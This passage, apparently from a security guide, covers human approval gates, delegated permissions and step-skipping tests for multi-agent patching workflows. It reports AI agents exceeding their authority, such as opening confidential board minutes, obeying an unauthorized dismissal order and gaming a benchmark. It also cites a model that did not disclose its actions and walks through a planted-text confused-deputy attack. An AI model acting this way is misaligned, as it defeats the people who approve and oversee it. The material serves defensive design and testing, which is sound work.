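Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, defines *consent integrity* by four conditions:

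- Trusted software outside the agent produces the description from the action itself.
- The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as data leaving the machine or permanent deletion.
- The approver sees the description and answers through a channel that the agent can't draw on or operate.
- No other action can run under that approval.

No program can explain every action, so Weng relaxes the second condition. If the software can't classify an action, it must mark the action as uninspectable and never present it as safe.

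Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of Python, removes obfuscation from shell commands, reads any local scripts they would run and shows the approver what it finds. It also hashes the approved command to detect substitutions, and in a small test it rejected all three substituted commands. Weng didn't build the trusted channel or the mechanism that forces every action through the checker, so the prototype doesn't establish consent integrity for a complete system.

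The main test used GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype flagged 90.0% of 1,330 commands and let the rest through without a warning. All the misses involved programs on its list of trusted tools. Weng then ran it on 28,798 examples of normal use, and it marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on that list. A longer list would mean fewer interruptions but more misses. These two tests are more informative than the prototype's perfect score on 22 malicious cases that Weng selected or wrote for it.

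The patching workflow can mostly avoid this trade-off. Its privileged steps use a few tools with fixed arguments, so a program can completely describe a call like `deploy(commit, environment)`. A team that lets the deployment agent run arbitrary shell commands loses this advantage. The approval page can still display the agent's explanation, but in a separate box labeled as written by the agent.

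### Proving that a person approved

Most security tokens do not prove that a named person approved one exact action before it ran. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual IETF draft, compares several existing formats, none of which does. Some identify the program making a request, and others attest that a machine is trustworthy or report that an event has occurred.

A signature from a device that the agent can't operate comes closer. For the deployment, the procedure could be:

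1. The gateway sends the stored action directly to the approval service.
2. The service notifies Cy on his phone, which no agent can access.
3. Cy opens the approval page there and reads the description that the service produced from the action.
4. He confirms with a passkey or security key that requires his fingerprint or PIN. The device signs a one-time challenge that the service has linked to the record's hash.
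5. The service checks the signature, confirms that Cy is eligible and stores the approval.

The service must create a new challenge for each request, so an old signature can't confirm a new action. It should also require a fingerprint or PIN, because a touch shows only that someone was near the device. Chat replies and emailed codes are weaker evidence if an agent can read or send messages from the approver's account.

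The separate screen matters as much as the key. Most security keys have no display, so Cy relies on the approval page to show him what he is signing. Weng explains that banks and hardware wallet makers solve this by sending transaction details from a secure chip straight to a trusted display. A phone that the agent can't reach is a reasonable substitute for most teams, though less secure than a dedicated device.

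The signature shows that someone able to unlock Cy's device confirmed this request. It doesn't show that Cy read it.

### Refusals, timeouts and changed circumstances

A refusal should end the run at the gate, as the workflow definition requires. The service stores the refusal with the action's hash and the reason. If an agent later requests the same action, the reviewer should see the earlier refusal and who gave it. Otherwise, an agent that keeps asking may eventually reach a busy reviewer who approves the action without knowing it was refused before.

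Giving the reason for a refusal also helps the agent choose its next step. Xu and colleagues gave agents 100 tasks that contained an attack. The agents safely completed nine when refusals came with no explanation, 37 when they came with structured feedback, and 55 when the agents replanned based on the stated reason.

An approval needs two time limits, one for the reviewer's answer and one for acting on it. The patching definition gives Ben three days to answer. If he doesn't answer, the service should treat the action as not approved. If he answers late, it should reject his answer and start a new request. The time limit for acting on an approval should be much shorter than three days, because Ben judged the repository as it was when he answered.

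According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), LangChain lets a reviewer approve, reject or edit a call. An edit creates a different action, even when it looks like an approval. If Ben changes the version to 2.4.0, the service must compute a new hash. Because Ben has now helped write the action, a strict team would ask someone else to approve it.

Circumstances can change even when the action doesn't. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) mentions evidence expiring and policies being replaced by new versions. The record should therefore include the policy version and the facts behind the decision, and the service that makes the change should check them just before making it, as Santos-Grueiro proposes.

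An approver may also withdraw consent while a call is in progress. In CapLease, the database orders the withdrawal and the start of the action. If the withdrawal comes first, the action can't begin. If the action has already started, recovery continues with the same key, which could mean sending a deployment after Cy has changed his mind. A stricter rule, which is safer for deployments, follows from *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026), which separates permission to send an action from permission to find out what happened to it. After a crash, the gateway could check whether the deployment had succeeded but not send it again.

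They tested recovery without a language model, in 336 histories on LangGraph and the workflow engine Temporal. One recovery method, which kept its records and compared them with the service's, passed all 42 of its histories on each system, with 21 completions, 15 refusals and six unknown outcomes. When the outcome was unknown, it kept the approval reserved so that nobody could use it for a second attempt.

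A technical failure also shouldn't produce an approval. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight checkpoints where a policy can allow an agent's action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it. It also covers *fail-closed* handling for cases where the system can't process the policy, the evidence or the verdict. Microsoft also lists "Fail Closed on Errors" among the design decisions for its Agent Governance Toolkit. The gateway already blocks calls when it can't reach its database, and it should do the same when the approval service is down.

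### Whether the approver notices anything

Even when all these controls work, Ben can approve a harmful patch without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as *approval fatigue*, where people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no harmful effect. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, a model that blocks risky actions.

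| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic gives the totals, the 800 commands that only the classifier stopped and the 6 that only the testers stopped. The other two cells follow by subtraction. Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

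Testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the planted prompt. If it didn't, part of the drop could come from differences between the people or tasks in long and short sessions.

### What the experiment shows about approval gates

The study has a large sample, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too big to be due to chance. It is good evidence that a steady stream of command prompts is a weak safeguard, but it is less informative about a gate where a named engineer approves one deployment.

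The testers weren't responsible for the code, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Cy would have to deal with a failed deployment. He would also see a few requests with supporting evidence, rather than a long series of commands in the middle of other work. Both differences should make him more careful. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a faulty patch is usually harder to recognize. So 13.6% could be too high or too low as an estimate of what Cy would catch.

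Anthropic sells the classifier and published the figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The article doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment, which matters because a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Among real sessions that a safety system had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested was also less common with the classifier (2.4% of sessions) than with manual approval (6.3%). But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

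Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many probably reject a plan because they want a different result, not because they have noticed a danger, so 39% isn't the rate at which they detect dangers. The figure is still more encouraging for formal gates, because it suggests that people read plans and form an opinion about them. Step 3 of the patching workflow requires this kind of judgment.

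Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A classifier would be a sensible extra check before the deployment gate, where it could stop dangerous requests before they reach Cy. It shouldn't replace his approval, because it missed 11% of the commands in Anthropic's test.

### How many gates to set

The number of decisions each person makes matters more than the number of gates in a definition. The patching workflow's two gates are reasonable for one patch a day, but at 30 patches a day they require 60 decisions. Nobody has shown that reviewers of formal requests tire at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, but a team shouldn't assume that its own reviewers won't tire.

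*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends using fixed rules to block forbidden actions first, then allow low-risk ones, so that only the rest go to a person. Some coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex, automatically approve operations that stay inside a sandbox and ask only about those that go outside it.

Muruaga decides which actions need approval with a weighted score:

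*I*(*a*) = *w*₁ · irreversibility + *w*₂ · reach + *w*₃ · sensitivity

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and an action needs approval if its score exceeds a threshold. Muruaga suggests choosing the threshold so that fewer than 1% of actions wrongly proceed without approval and the approval burden stays below 15%. But with equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, an irreversible action whose reach and sensitivity are both 0.1 scores only 0.4 and needs no approval. The team should therefore always require approval for the privileged scopes on its list and use the score only to add gates.

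Similar requests can share one decision. If ten repositories need the same update, Ben can review a list of ten actions, and the service can store a separate single-use hash for each. A record with one general description and ten uses would let an agent patch the same repository ten times. Santos-Grueiro applies the same principle to standing permissions and requires the service to derive a separate permission for each exact action from a recorded scope.

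Formal gates shouldn't offer a "don't ask again" button. At a deployment gate, it would turn Cy's approval of one release into approval of every later one. The option is convenient for routine work, and according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either chosen it for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks.

### What the approver should see

An approval page can describe one action accurately without showing why it is dangerous. For example, a patcher that weakens a test during step 4 stays within every step's permissions but lets an untested patch reach production. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with a review that restates the user's intent, identifies the exact action, shows its combined effect with earlier actions and lets the reviewer check each claim. A complete log contains the same facts, but the reviewer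 has to piece them together.

For the deployment gate, Cy's page could show this:

| Item | What Cy sees |
|---|---|
| Intent | Ana asked to fix a known flaw in `parser-lib` |
| Exact action | Deploy commit `9c41e7a` to the production payment service, once, before 17:00 |
| Combined effect | Changes two files: `package.json`, and **a test file that the approved plan doesn't mention** |
| Evidence | The test service reports a pass for this commit (link to results) |
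| If it goes wrong | The team can restore the old version, but not records that the new one deletes |
| Agent's explanation | "Routine security update" (written by the deployment agent) |

Software should fill in every row except the last from records that agents can't edit. The unexpected file needs the most prominent place on the page, because it is the one item that should change Cy's answer. If every request has a red warning, he will learn to ignore them.

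The team can test its reviewers much as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a fake request that no service will execute. Reviewers should know that the tests happen, but not when. If Cy approves several fake requests that contain an unexplained file, the team should first send him fewer requests or improve the page, because a third gate would only give him more to read.

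## Keeping privileges from growing when agents delegate

One agent often decides what a privileged call should do, and another makes the call. In the patching workflow, the planner chooses a change based on the analyser's findings, and the patcher writes it to the repository. Each hand-off can let an agent cause an action that its own token doesn't allow.

### The confused deputy

If a read-only analyser gets the patcher to change a login file, the patcher becomes a *confused deputy*, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) applies the term to agents led by planted text to use a permission in a way that whoever granted it didn't intend.

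Goswami illustrates the problem with a low-privilege classifier that tricks the patcher into changing critical system files. Suppose step 1 includes such a classifier, which has only `repo:read` permission. It reads public descriptions of security flaws and ranks them by severity.

1. An attacker publishes a description claiming that the fix also requires turning off signature checks in `auth/login.js`.
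2. The classifier copies the claim into its findings.
3. The planner adds the change to the patch plan.
4. The reviewer finds the plan plausible and approves it.
5. The patcher, whose token carries `repo:write`, makes the change.

No agent exceeded its scopes or skipped a step. A gateway that restricts step 4 to `package.json` would block the last call, but some patches have to change source code and need a wider rule.

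### The narrowing rule

When one agent delegates to another, the second agent's scopes must be a subset of its delegator's scopes and of the scopes its step allows. The most that an agent can receive is:

*S*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *P*ᵢ ∩ *R*ᵢ

*S*ᵢ₋₁ is the delegator's set of scopes, *P*ᵢ is the set the step allows, and *R*ᵢ is the set the new agent requests.

For example, a supervisor agent starts the run with the authority Ana granted. At step 4 it delegates to the patcher, which starts a helper to find code that uses `parser-lib`. The helper needs only `repo:read`, but planted text in a source file leads it to request `deploy:production` too.

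- **Supervisor:** *S*₀ = {`repo:read`, `repo:write`, `test:run`, `deploy:production`}
- **Patcher:** *S*₁ = *S*₀ ∩ {`repo:read`, `repo:write`} ∩ {`repo:read`, `repo:write`} = {`repo:read`, `repo:write`}
- **Helper:** *S*₂ = *S*₁ ∩ {`repo:read`, `repo:write`} ∩ {`repo:read`, `deploy:production`} = {`repo:read`}

The definition lists only `repo:write` for step 4. That scope includes reading, so software has to expand it into separate read and write scopes before comparing the sets. Otherwise, the helper would receive nothing.

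It is safer for the server to refuse the whole request than to issue the helper a token for `repo:read` alone, because a search helper that asks to deploy software has probably read something malicious.

Both limits are necessary. Without the step's limit, the supervisor could pass `deploy:production` to the patcher. Without the delegator's limit, a trial run that Ana had restricted to read access could still write to the repository, because step 4 allows writes.

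The rule also applies to file paths, spending limits and expiry times. Spending limits need an extra check, because several agents can each receive the full amount. *AIP* treats a budget as a ceiling for each token and doesn't track total spending. If a supervisor with a $5 budget gives ten agents $5 each, every token is valid, but together the agents can spend $50. The gateway therefore has to track the run's total spending.

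Teams also have to distinguish handing over work from delegating authority. In Goswami's example, the chain runs from the supervisor through the planner to the patcher. But the planner in the patching workflow needs no scopes, so under the narrowing rule it couldn't give the patcher `repo:write`. If the planner held that scope just to pass it on, an attacker who controlled the planner could use it. It is better for the supervisor to delegate directly to each agent and for the log to record hand-offs of work separately.

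### Why narrowing doesn't stop a misleading report

Narrowing permissions doesn't prevent the attack through the classifier, because the supervisor validly delegated `repo:write` to the patcher and the classifier passed on only text. *AIP* states that its tokens can't prevent the harmful use of permitted tools.

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their authorization system blocks confused deputies by limiting each agent to the actions in its grant. It therefore can't stop an attacker from steering an agent towards a harmful action that the grant allows. They describe limits on what an agent may do and controls on which data may influence it as complementary.

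Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, describe a system of the second kind, called PFI. It divides an assistant into a trusted agent with the user's full permissions and an untrusted agent with few or none:

1. When a tool returns untrusted data, PFI stores the data and gives the trusted agent only a label, such as `#DATA0`.
2. If the trusted agent needs a fact from the data, it asks the untrusted agent to extract it. The answer also comes back as a label.
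3. The trusted agent can use a label in a tool call, and PFI substitutes the real data. If the untrusted agent's permissions wouldn't allow that call, PFI asks the user first.
4. If the trusted agent needs to follow instructions in the data, PFI again asks the user before revealing them.

Each request to the user shows the data, where it came from and how the agent wants to use it. In the classifier example, the reviewer would learn that the change to `auth/login.js` came from a public web page. PFI handles a single assistant, so using it with several agents would require keeping the labels attached to the notes they pass to each other.

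### What Prompt Flow Integrity achieved

Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four models from 2024 on modified versions of AgentDojo and AgentBench OS, a set of tasks for agents that use a command line. The attacks included planted instructions and misleading data, such as phishing links and false information.

| Benchmark | Measure | Ordinary agent | PFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed without a successful attack | 27.84% | 55.67% |
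| AgentDojo | Tasks with a successful attack, by model | 39–81% | 0% |
| AgentBench OS | Tasks completed without a successful attack | 2.63% | 67.79% |
| AgentBench OS | Tasks with a successful attack, by model | 95–100% | 0% |

The zeros depend on counting an attack as stopped as soon as PFI warned the user, even though a real user might approve the action. A system that asked about every tool call also scored zero, but it raised 4.11 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 1.49 for PFI. That could still be too many, given how often Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. In the patching workflow, the warning should appear on the existing approval page instead of in a separate prompt.

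PFI also made agents slower and less capable. Latency rose by 63% on AgentDojo and by 215% on AgentBench OS. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed but the PFI agent didn't, and traced about three-quarters of the failures to models mishandling untrusted data, for instance by using invalid labels.

Newer models may be better at resisting instructions planted in a document, but they can still be misled by false information in it. Of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted planted instructions best, with successful attacks in 12% of AgentDojo tasks, but misleading data still succeeded in 38%.

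The patching workflow can get some of this protection more simply by restricting what the classifier may pass on. The classifier could output only a package name, a version number and a severity from 1 to 5, and software would check that the package and version exist. The classifier could then no longer pass on the claim about `auth/login.js`, although an attacker could still get it to recommend a harmful version.

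### The reimbursement experiment

When a request passes through several agents, the last service needs a reliable record of the original authority. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested such a record with Agent2Agent, a protocol for messaging and task coordination between agents. In their synthetic healthcare example, a client sends a reimbursement request to a patient agent. The request then goes through a hospital agent to an insurance agent, which decides whether to approve it.

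Each sender signs its message with a private key. A separate authorization record travels with the request and covers details such as the maximum amount, the beneficiary and the path between agents. An HMAC protects this record, using one key shared by all the components that create or check it.

The researchers tried 15 attacks, including impersonating a sender, changing the amount and replaying an old request. The system rejected 14. In the remaining attack, they added `approve_reimbursement` to the permissions that the patient agent passed to the hospital agent. The path check accepted this because it compared only the order of the agents and the destination, not the permissions at each hop. They ran this test on that check alone, so it doesn't show that an outsider without the shared key could defeat the whole system.

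A separate experiment defeated the whole system by giving the hospital agent both its own signing key and the shared key. The agent raised the maximum from €120 to €9,000, recalculated the hash and the HMAC, and signed a new request. The altered claim passed every check, including the insurance agent's. A valid HMAC showed only that someone with the shared key had produced the record.

The system also accepted all 400 legitimate runs and rejected all 500 repetitions of five of the attacks. The repetitions add little evidence because the checks are deterministic. Median processing time was 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network delays, and the data sent grew from 513 to 3,870 bytes. The agents followed a fixed path that all of them knew, so the experiment doesn't show how the design performs when agents choose their own partners. The €9,000 result would apply to any design where an intermediary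 can rewrite the original authorization. One remedy is for the originator to sign the limit with a private key that no intermediary holds.

### Four ways to record a chain

For Goswami's token, the authorization server hashes the agents' names without a secret key, as it does the completed steps. The names again come from the application's request, so a compromised application can leave out an agent or add one that never took part. The server SHOULD check that every agent is registered and that each delegation was valid, but it needs its own record of who delegated to whom to check the delegations.

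*AIP* uses a token made of signed blocks. The first block sets the scopes, budget, expiry and maximum delegation depth. Each delegating agent adds a block, signed with its own key, that can keep or reduce those limits but not raise them. Any service can check the whole chain without contacting a central server. However, a captured token works until it expires, so an agent could lend its token to a helper without adding a block, and the helper wouldn't appear in the chain.

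In Dantuluri and Sundi's design, agents can't create tokens for each other. An agent sends its token to a broker, which issues a new, short-lived token with the same scopes or fewer and ties it to the receiving agent's identity. The broker also checks every tool call. It uses HMAC, as the reimbursement system did, but only the broker has the key. An agent can still hide a helper from the broker by making tool calls on the helper's behalf.

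*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) also proposes a central service that replaces the token at each hop. The replacement keeps the original user and the first agent, names the current agent and adds one to a hop count. Its scopes can only narrow, which contradicts *AIP*'s description of transaction tokens as having no such rule. If an agent passes on its old token instead of requesting a replacement, the recorded chain is out of date. Replacement is normally recommended (SHOULD), but it is required (MUST) where services enforce rules about the hop count or the agents' assurance levels.

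| Record | Who can forge it | How someone can shorten it | Is the workflow step included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goswami's hash | The agents' application, before the server signs the token | The application leaves out a name | Yes |
| *AIP* | Anyone with the first signer's key. An agent's key allows only false entries in that agent's name | An agent lends its token without adding a block | No dedicated field |
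| Dantuluri and Sundi's broker | The broker or anyone with its key | An agent makes calls for an unlisted helper | No dedicated field |
| Raut's replacement tokens | The token service or anyone with its key | An agent passes on the old token | Not among the chain details for agents |

Only Goswami's format identifies the workflow step by default, but its chain is the least reliable. For a workflow inside one company, a central exchange is probably the best choice. The authorization server already has the run's record, so it can narrow the scopes and add the run and step to each new token. *AIP* is more useful when agents belong to different companies or when a service can't reach a central server.

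The tests of these designs provide only modest evidence. *AIP* rejected all 600 attacks in its paper's own test, which repeated six kinds of attack 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens missed two kinds, delegations that went too deep and delegations that lacked an explanation, but they have no rules on either.

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens, as expected from a correct HMAC check. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The size of the reduction depends on the size of the simulated environment, but the result illustrates the value of narrow grants. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product, and they haven't released the broker's code or tested the broker with a live model.

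Other formats are also in development. One draft submitted to the IETF defines tokens that enforce narrower permissions at each delegation, including limits on tool arguments, without contacting the first issuer. IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) adds a `delegation_chain` claim that records delegations across several agents and organizations. Teams that adopt any of these formats now should expect them to change.

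### Two readings of Goswami's chain

Goswami's draft is inconsistent about whether an agent requesting a token should include itself in the chain. In section 4.3.4, the server verifies that the requesting agent is the last entry. In section 6.6, the requesting agent, a patcher, sends a chain that lists only its predecessors, and the server adds the patcher before computing the hash.

| Request from the patcher | Server that follows 4.3.4 | Server that follows 6.6 |
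|---|---|---|
| `["supervisor-agent", "patch-planner"]` | Rejects it, because the planner is last | Adds the patcher and hashes three names |
| `["supervisor-agent", "patch-planner", "vulnerability-patcher-v1"]` | Accepts it and hashes three names | May add the patcher again and hash four names |

Two developers could each follow part of the draft and build products that don't work together. The supervisor's first request in section 6.6 has an empty chain, so applying section 4.3.4 strictly would stop the run before step 1. In the bottom-right case, the server would issue a token, but a resource server expecting three names would compute a different hash and might report tampering. A depth limit could also be off by one.

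The draft's other sections conflict on this point. The parameter description calls the chain a list of parent agents, which supports section 6.6, but the chain in the sample request beside it ends with the patcher. Until the draft is corrected, it is safer for the application to send only the predecessors and for the server to add the requester, because the server can then use the identity it has just checked. The server should reject a request whose chain already ends with the requester, rather than assume which rule the application followed.

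### Limits on depth

A depth limit stops agents from delegating work endlessly. *AIP* allows three delegations by default, and its verifiers reject any token with more than the limit. Goswami recommends a limit but doesn't give a number. The patching workflow needs two delegations, one from the supervisor to the patcher and one from the patcher to its helper.

Depth limits don't restrict how many agents one agent can start. If each agent delegates to ten others, three levels of delegation produce 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 new agents. Even if each has a narrow scope, together they may overload a service or use up a budget, so the server should also limit the number of active tokens per run.

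### Revoking authority down the chain

If an operator discovers at 16:02 that an attacker controls the patcher, cancelling the patcher's token isn't enough, because the helper's token came from the patcher's authority and may still work. Goswami recommends revoking every token in a chain when a parent agent is compromised. A resource server can't read the agents' names from the hash, so the authorization server needs a record that links each token to its parent. The draft also recommends keeping a record of chains on the server.

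When a token is revoked, Dantuluri and Sundi's broker also revokes every token derived from it. One of their 11 attacks used the child of a revoked token, and the broker refused it. Revocation takes effect quickly because every call goes through the broker. *AIP* instead recommends tokens that last less than an hour, with an optional revocation list for high-security uses. A service that doesn't check the list could accept the patcher's writes until its token expires, even after it is revoked.

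For privileged steps, the server should do the following:

1. Block the compromised agent from getting new tokens.
2. Revoke its current tokens and all their descendants.
3. Suspend the run, so that the gateway refuses further calls.
4. Find out what happened to any action already in progress.

When the server issues a child token, it must check in the same database transaction that the parent token is still valid. Otherwise, the patcher could create a new helper during the revocation. A child token also shouldn't outlast its parent, or an agent could extend its access by delegating just before its own token expires.

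Revoking tokens doesn't remove the influence of text that other agents have already read. If the attacker controlled the classifier instead, revoking the classifier's token would leave the patcher's token valid, because the supervisor issued it. The operator would have to use the run's records to find every plan based on the classifier's findings, withdraw approval of those plans and repeat the work from step 1.

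## Testing whether steps can be skipped

Even without an attacker, agents break procedural rules often enough to justify controls outside the agent. Published rates range from a few percent of runs to more than half, depending on what the researchers count as a violation and how strongly they tempt the agent. Because these rates measure the agents and not the controls, a team still has to test its own validator and gateway with faulty workflow definitions and forbidden calls.

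### How often agents exceed their authority

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks in areas such as cloud administration, finance and office work. The agent could finish each task with authorized tools, but it also had tools that offered an unauthorized shortcut. In one task, a user wanted a summary of a quarterly financial report for the marketing team. The agent only had to read the report and send an email. One model noticed a reference to an upcoming board meeting, opened the confidential board minutes and added next quarter's budget plans to the summary.

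The researchers listed the forbidden calls in advance, and a program counted a violation whenever an agent made one of those calls. A language model separately judged whether the agent had completed the task.

| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its authority | Completed it without exceeding its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
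| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The most common violation was reading data that the task didn't need. Llama-4-Maverick had the lowest violation rate, mainly because it did little of the work. Similarly, when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to write a plan before acting, its violation rate fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of its violation-free runs that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%.

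These rates come from a stress test and don't estimate what happens in ordinary use. The researchers tried out each task on two models and revised it if the models rarely took a shortcut or couldn't finish. About 88% of the tasks needed at least one revision. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of the two trial models, which may partly explain why it has the highest rate. Many of the limits were unstated professional norms, so a real user might not object to every call the program counted.

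The violations were usually avoidable, since 86% of the tasks were completed without a violation in at least one run. However, a human auditor who checked 20 tasks found a fully valid authorized route in only 14.

OpenAI found a related problem in internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, and in September 2026 it shelved the model's October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized scope without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorized behaviour. Both articles rely on a Wall Street Journal report, and neither gives a violation rate.

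### Correct results without the required check

Suppose an airline allows free cancellation within 24 hours of booking. A customer says he booked this morning, and the agent cancels the reservation without looking up the booking time. If the customer told the truth, the final database is correct, and the agent passes a test that checks only the final database. But the agent would also have cancelled the reservation if the customer had lied.

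*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents skip a required lookup but still reach the correct result. The study used the airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. For each call that changed data, a program identified the information the airline's rules required and checked whether any of the agent's earlier calls had supplied it. The program counted a near-miss if the agent had never obtained the information but the final database was correct.

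Six models each did 200 runs. Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which an agent changed data. The most common failure was moving a customer onto a flight without first checking its status. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ. The study also left out rules that require the customer's confirmation, which are the rules most like an approval gate.

A program that measures skipped checks can be wrong. One of the researchers checked about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7% of them. A program written by Claude Sonnet 4 found the same near-misses, but one written by GPT-5.1-Codex gave rates of 17% and 20% for the two agents in the sample. A team that uses such a program should compare some of its results with a person's judgment before trusting the rate.

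*PolicyGuide* applies a similar test to individual calls. With an ordinary agent, 25.4% of the data-changing calls in successful airline runs and 47.6% in successful retail runs lacked a required lookup. These are shares of calls, so they aren't comparable with Rabinovich and colleagues' shares of runs.

An agent can also get full credit by working around a rule. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. The run received full credit because the benchmark's expected outcome was a cancellation.

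In the patching workflow, an outcome test would compare the running service with a correctly patched one. If the deployment agent skips step 5 and the patch happens to work, the two are identical, so the test must also examine the order of calls. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) presents a tool that does this by extracting rules from an agent's prompt and checking the full record of a run against them. Because the tool uses a model to do so, a person should check its results too.

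### Why the rates differ

In Cao and colleagues' tests, models that completed more tasks also tended to commit more violations. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports the opposite on τ²-bench. A judging model found violations in 9.7% of all runs, with rates of about 15% for the two smallest models and 5% to 8% for the three larger ones. The two results probably reflect different kinds of failure. Better models make fewer mistakes with a rule they have read, but they also get further into a task and find more ways to use access they weren't meant to use.

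Long procedures are harder to follow. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. As of July 2026, the best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of runs. A run failed if it missed any one of about 13 requirements, and only 28% of the requirements concerned forbidden actions, so not every failed run broke a rule about approvals or order.

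In one task, a handbook allowed only two named people to authorize a dismissal. When a vice-president who wasn't one of them ordered an immediate dismissal by email, GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run that the researchers examined. In one of these runs, it searched for the required authorization, found none and went ahead. In another task, an analyst had approved his own $7,500 item. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the approval, then misidentified him in its reasoning as the finance controller and cleared the item. A rule enforced outside the model would have stopped both actions by comparing the approver's account with a list of authorized approvers.

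Some apparent violations come from faults in the written policy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking whether the rule is ambiguous or doesn't cover the case, and whether a competent person could defend the same decision. A team should make these checks on each apparent violation in its own tests, because an ambiguous rule needs rewriting before software can enforce it.

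### Testing the validator with faulty definitions

Mutation testing means putting deliberate faults into something correct and counting how many a checker catches. For the validator, the team starts with the patching definition, including the deployment approval gate between steps 5 and 6, and makes one change at a time:

| Change | Fault | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete step 3 and connect step 2 to step 4 | The patcher can write without approval | Dominance test |
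| Add an arrow from step 2 to step 4 | Some runs avoid the gate | Dominance test |
| Add a step 7 that revises the plan after a failed test and leads to step 4 | An old approval covers a new plan | Search from every step that changes a plan |
| Replace the deployment gate with a second plan approval | Nobody approves the deployment | Gate type required for `deploy:production` |
| Give the analyser `repo:write` | A read-only step can change code | Smallest set of scopes |
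| Add an agent's account to the approvers' group | An agent can approve | Approver check |
| Let only Ana approve plans and only Ana request patches | No valid assignment of people exists | Satisfiability check |

The validator should reject each definition for the right reason. If the test deletes step 3 without reconnecting its neighbours, the validator will report a transition to a missing step, and the team won't learn whether the dominance test works. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which tests records of agents' runs instead of definitions, plants each fault so that only one of its three layers of checks can detect it. The results therefore show which layers work, although real faults may be detectable by several layers or none.

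A program can generate many of these changes. Leaving aside the exits after a refusal or failed test, the seven steps form a single line with six arrows. Another 36 arrows could connect two different steps. Fifteen of them skip forward past a required step, and 21 lead back and create a loop. Adding each arrow separately gives 36 definitions, and if the team bans loops, the validator should reject them all. Testing them takes well under a second, and any that pass show which arrows the validator would miss.

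The team should also make harmless changes, such as renaming a step everywhere it appears or changing the order of entries in the file. A validator that rejected everything would catch every fault, so the team should report both the share of faults caught and the share of harmless changes rejected. Whenever a faulty definition gets into real use, the team should add that fault to the tests.

If someone removes `deploy:production` from the validator's list of privileged scopes, a definition with no deployment gate will pass because the validator no longer treats that scope as privileged. The list therefore needs the same protection and review as the definitions.

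### Testing enforcement with scripted calls

To test enforcement, the team needs a copy of the system with its own database, a disposable repository and a deployment target that no users depend on. A script sends the exact calls the team wants to test, because a model might not send a forbidden call or might take hours to reach the right step.

The following tests use the two approvals described earlier. Ben approved updating `parser-lib` from 2.3.1 to 2.3.4, and Cy approved one deployment of commit `9c41e7a`. Every log entry should also include the run, step, key and time.

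| Test | Expected refusal | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
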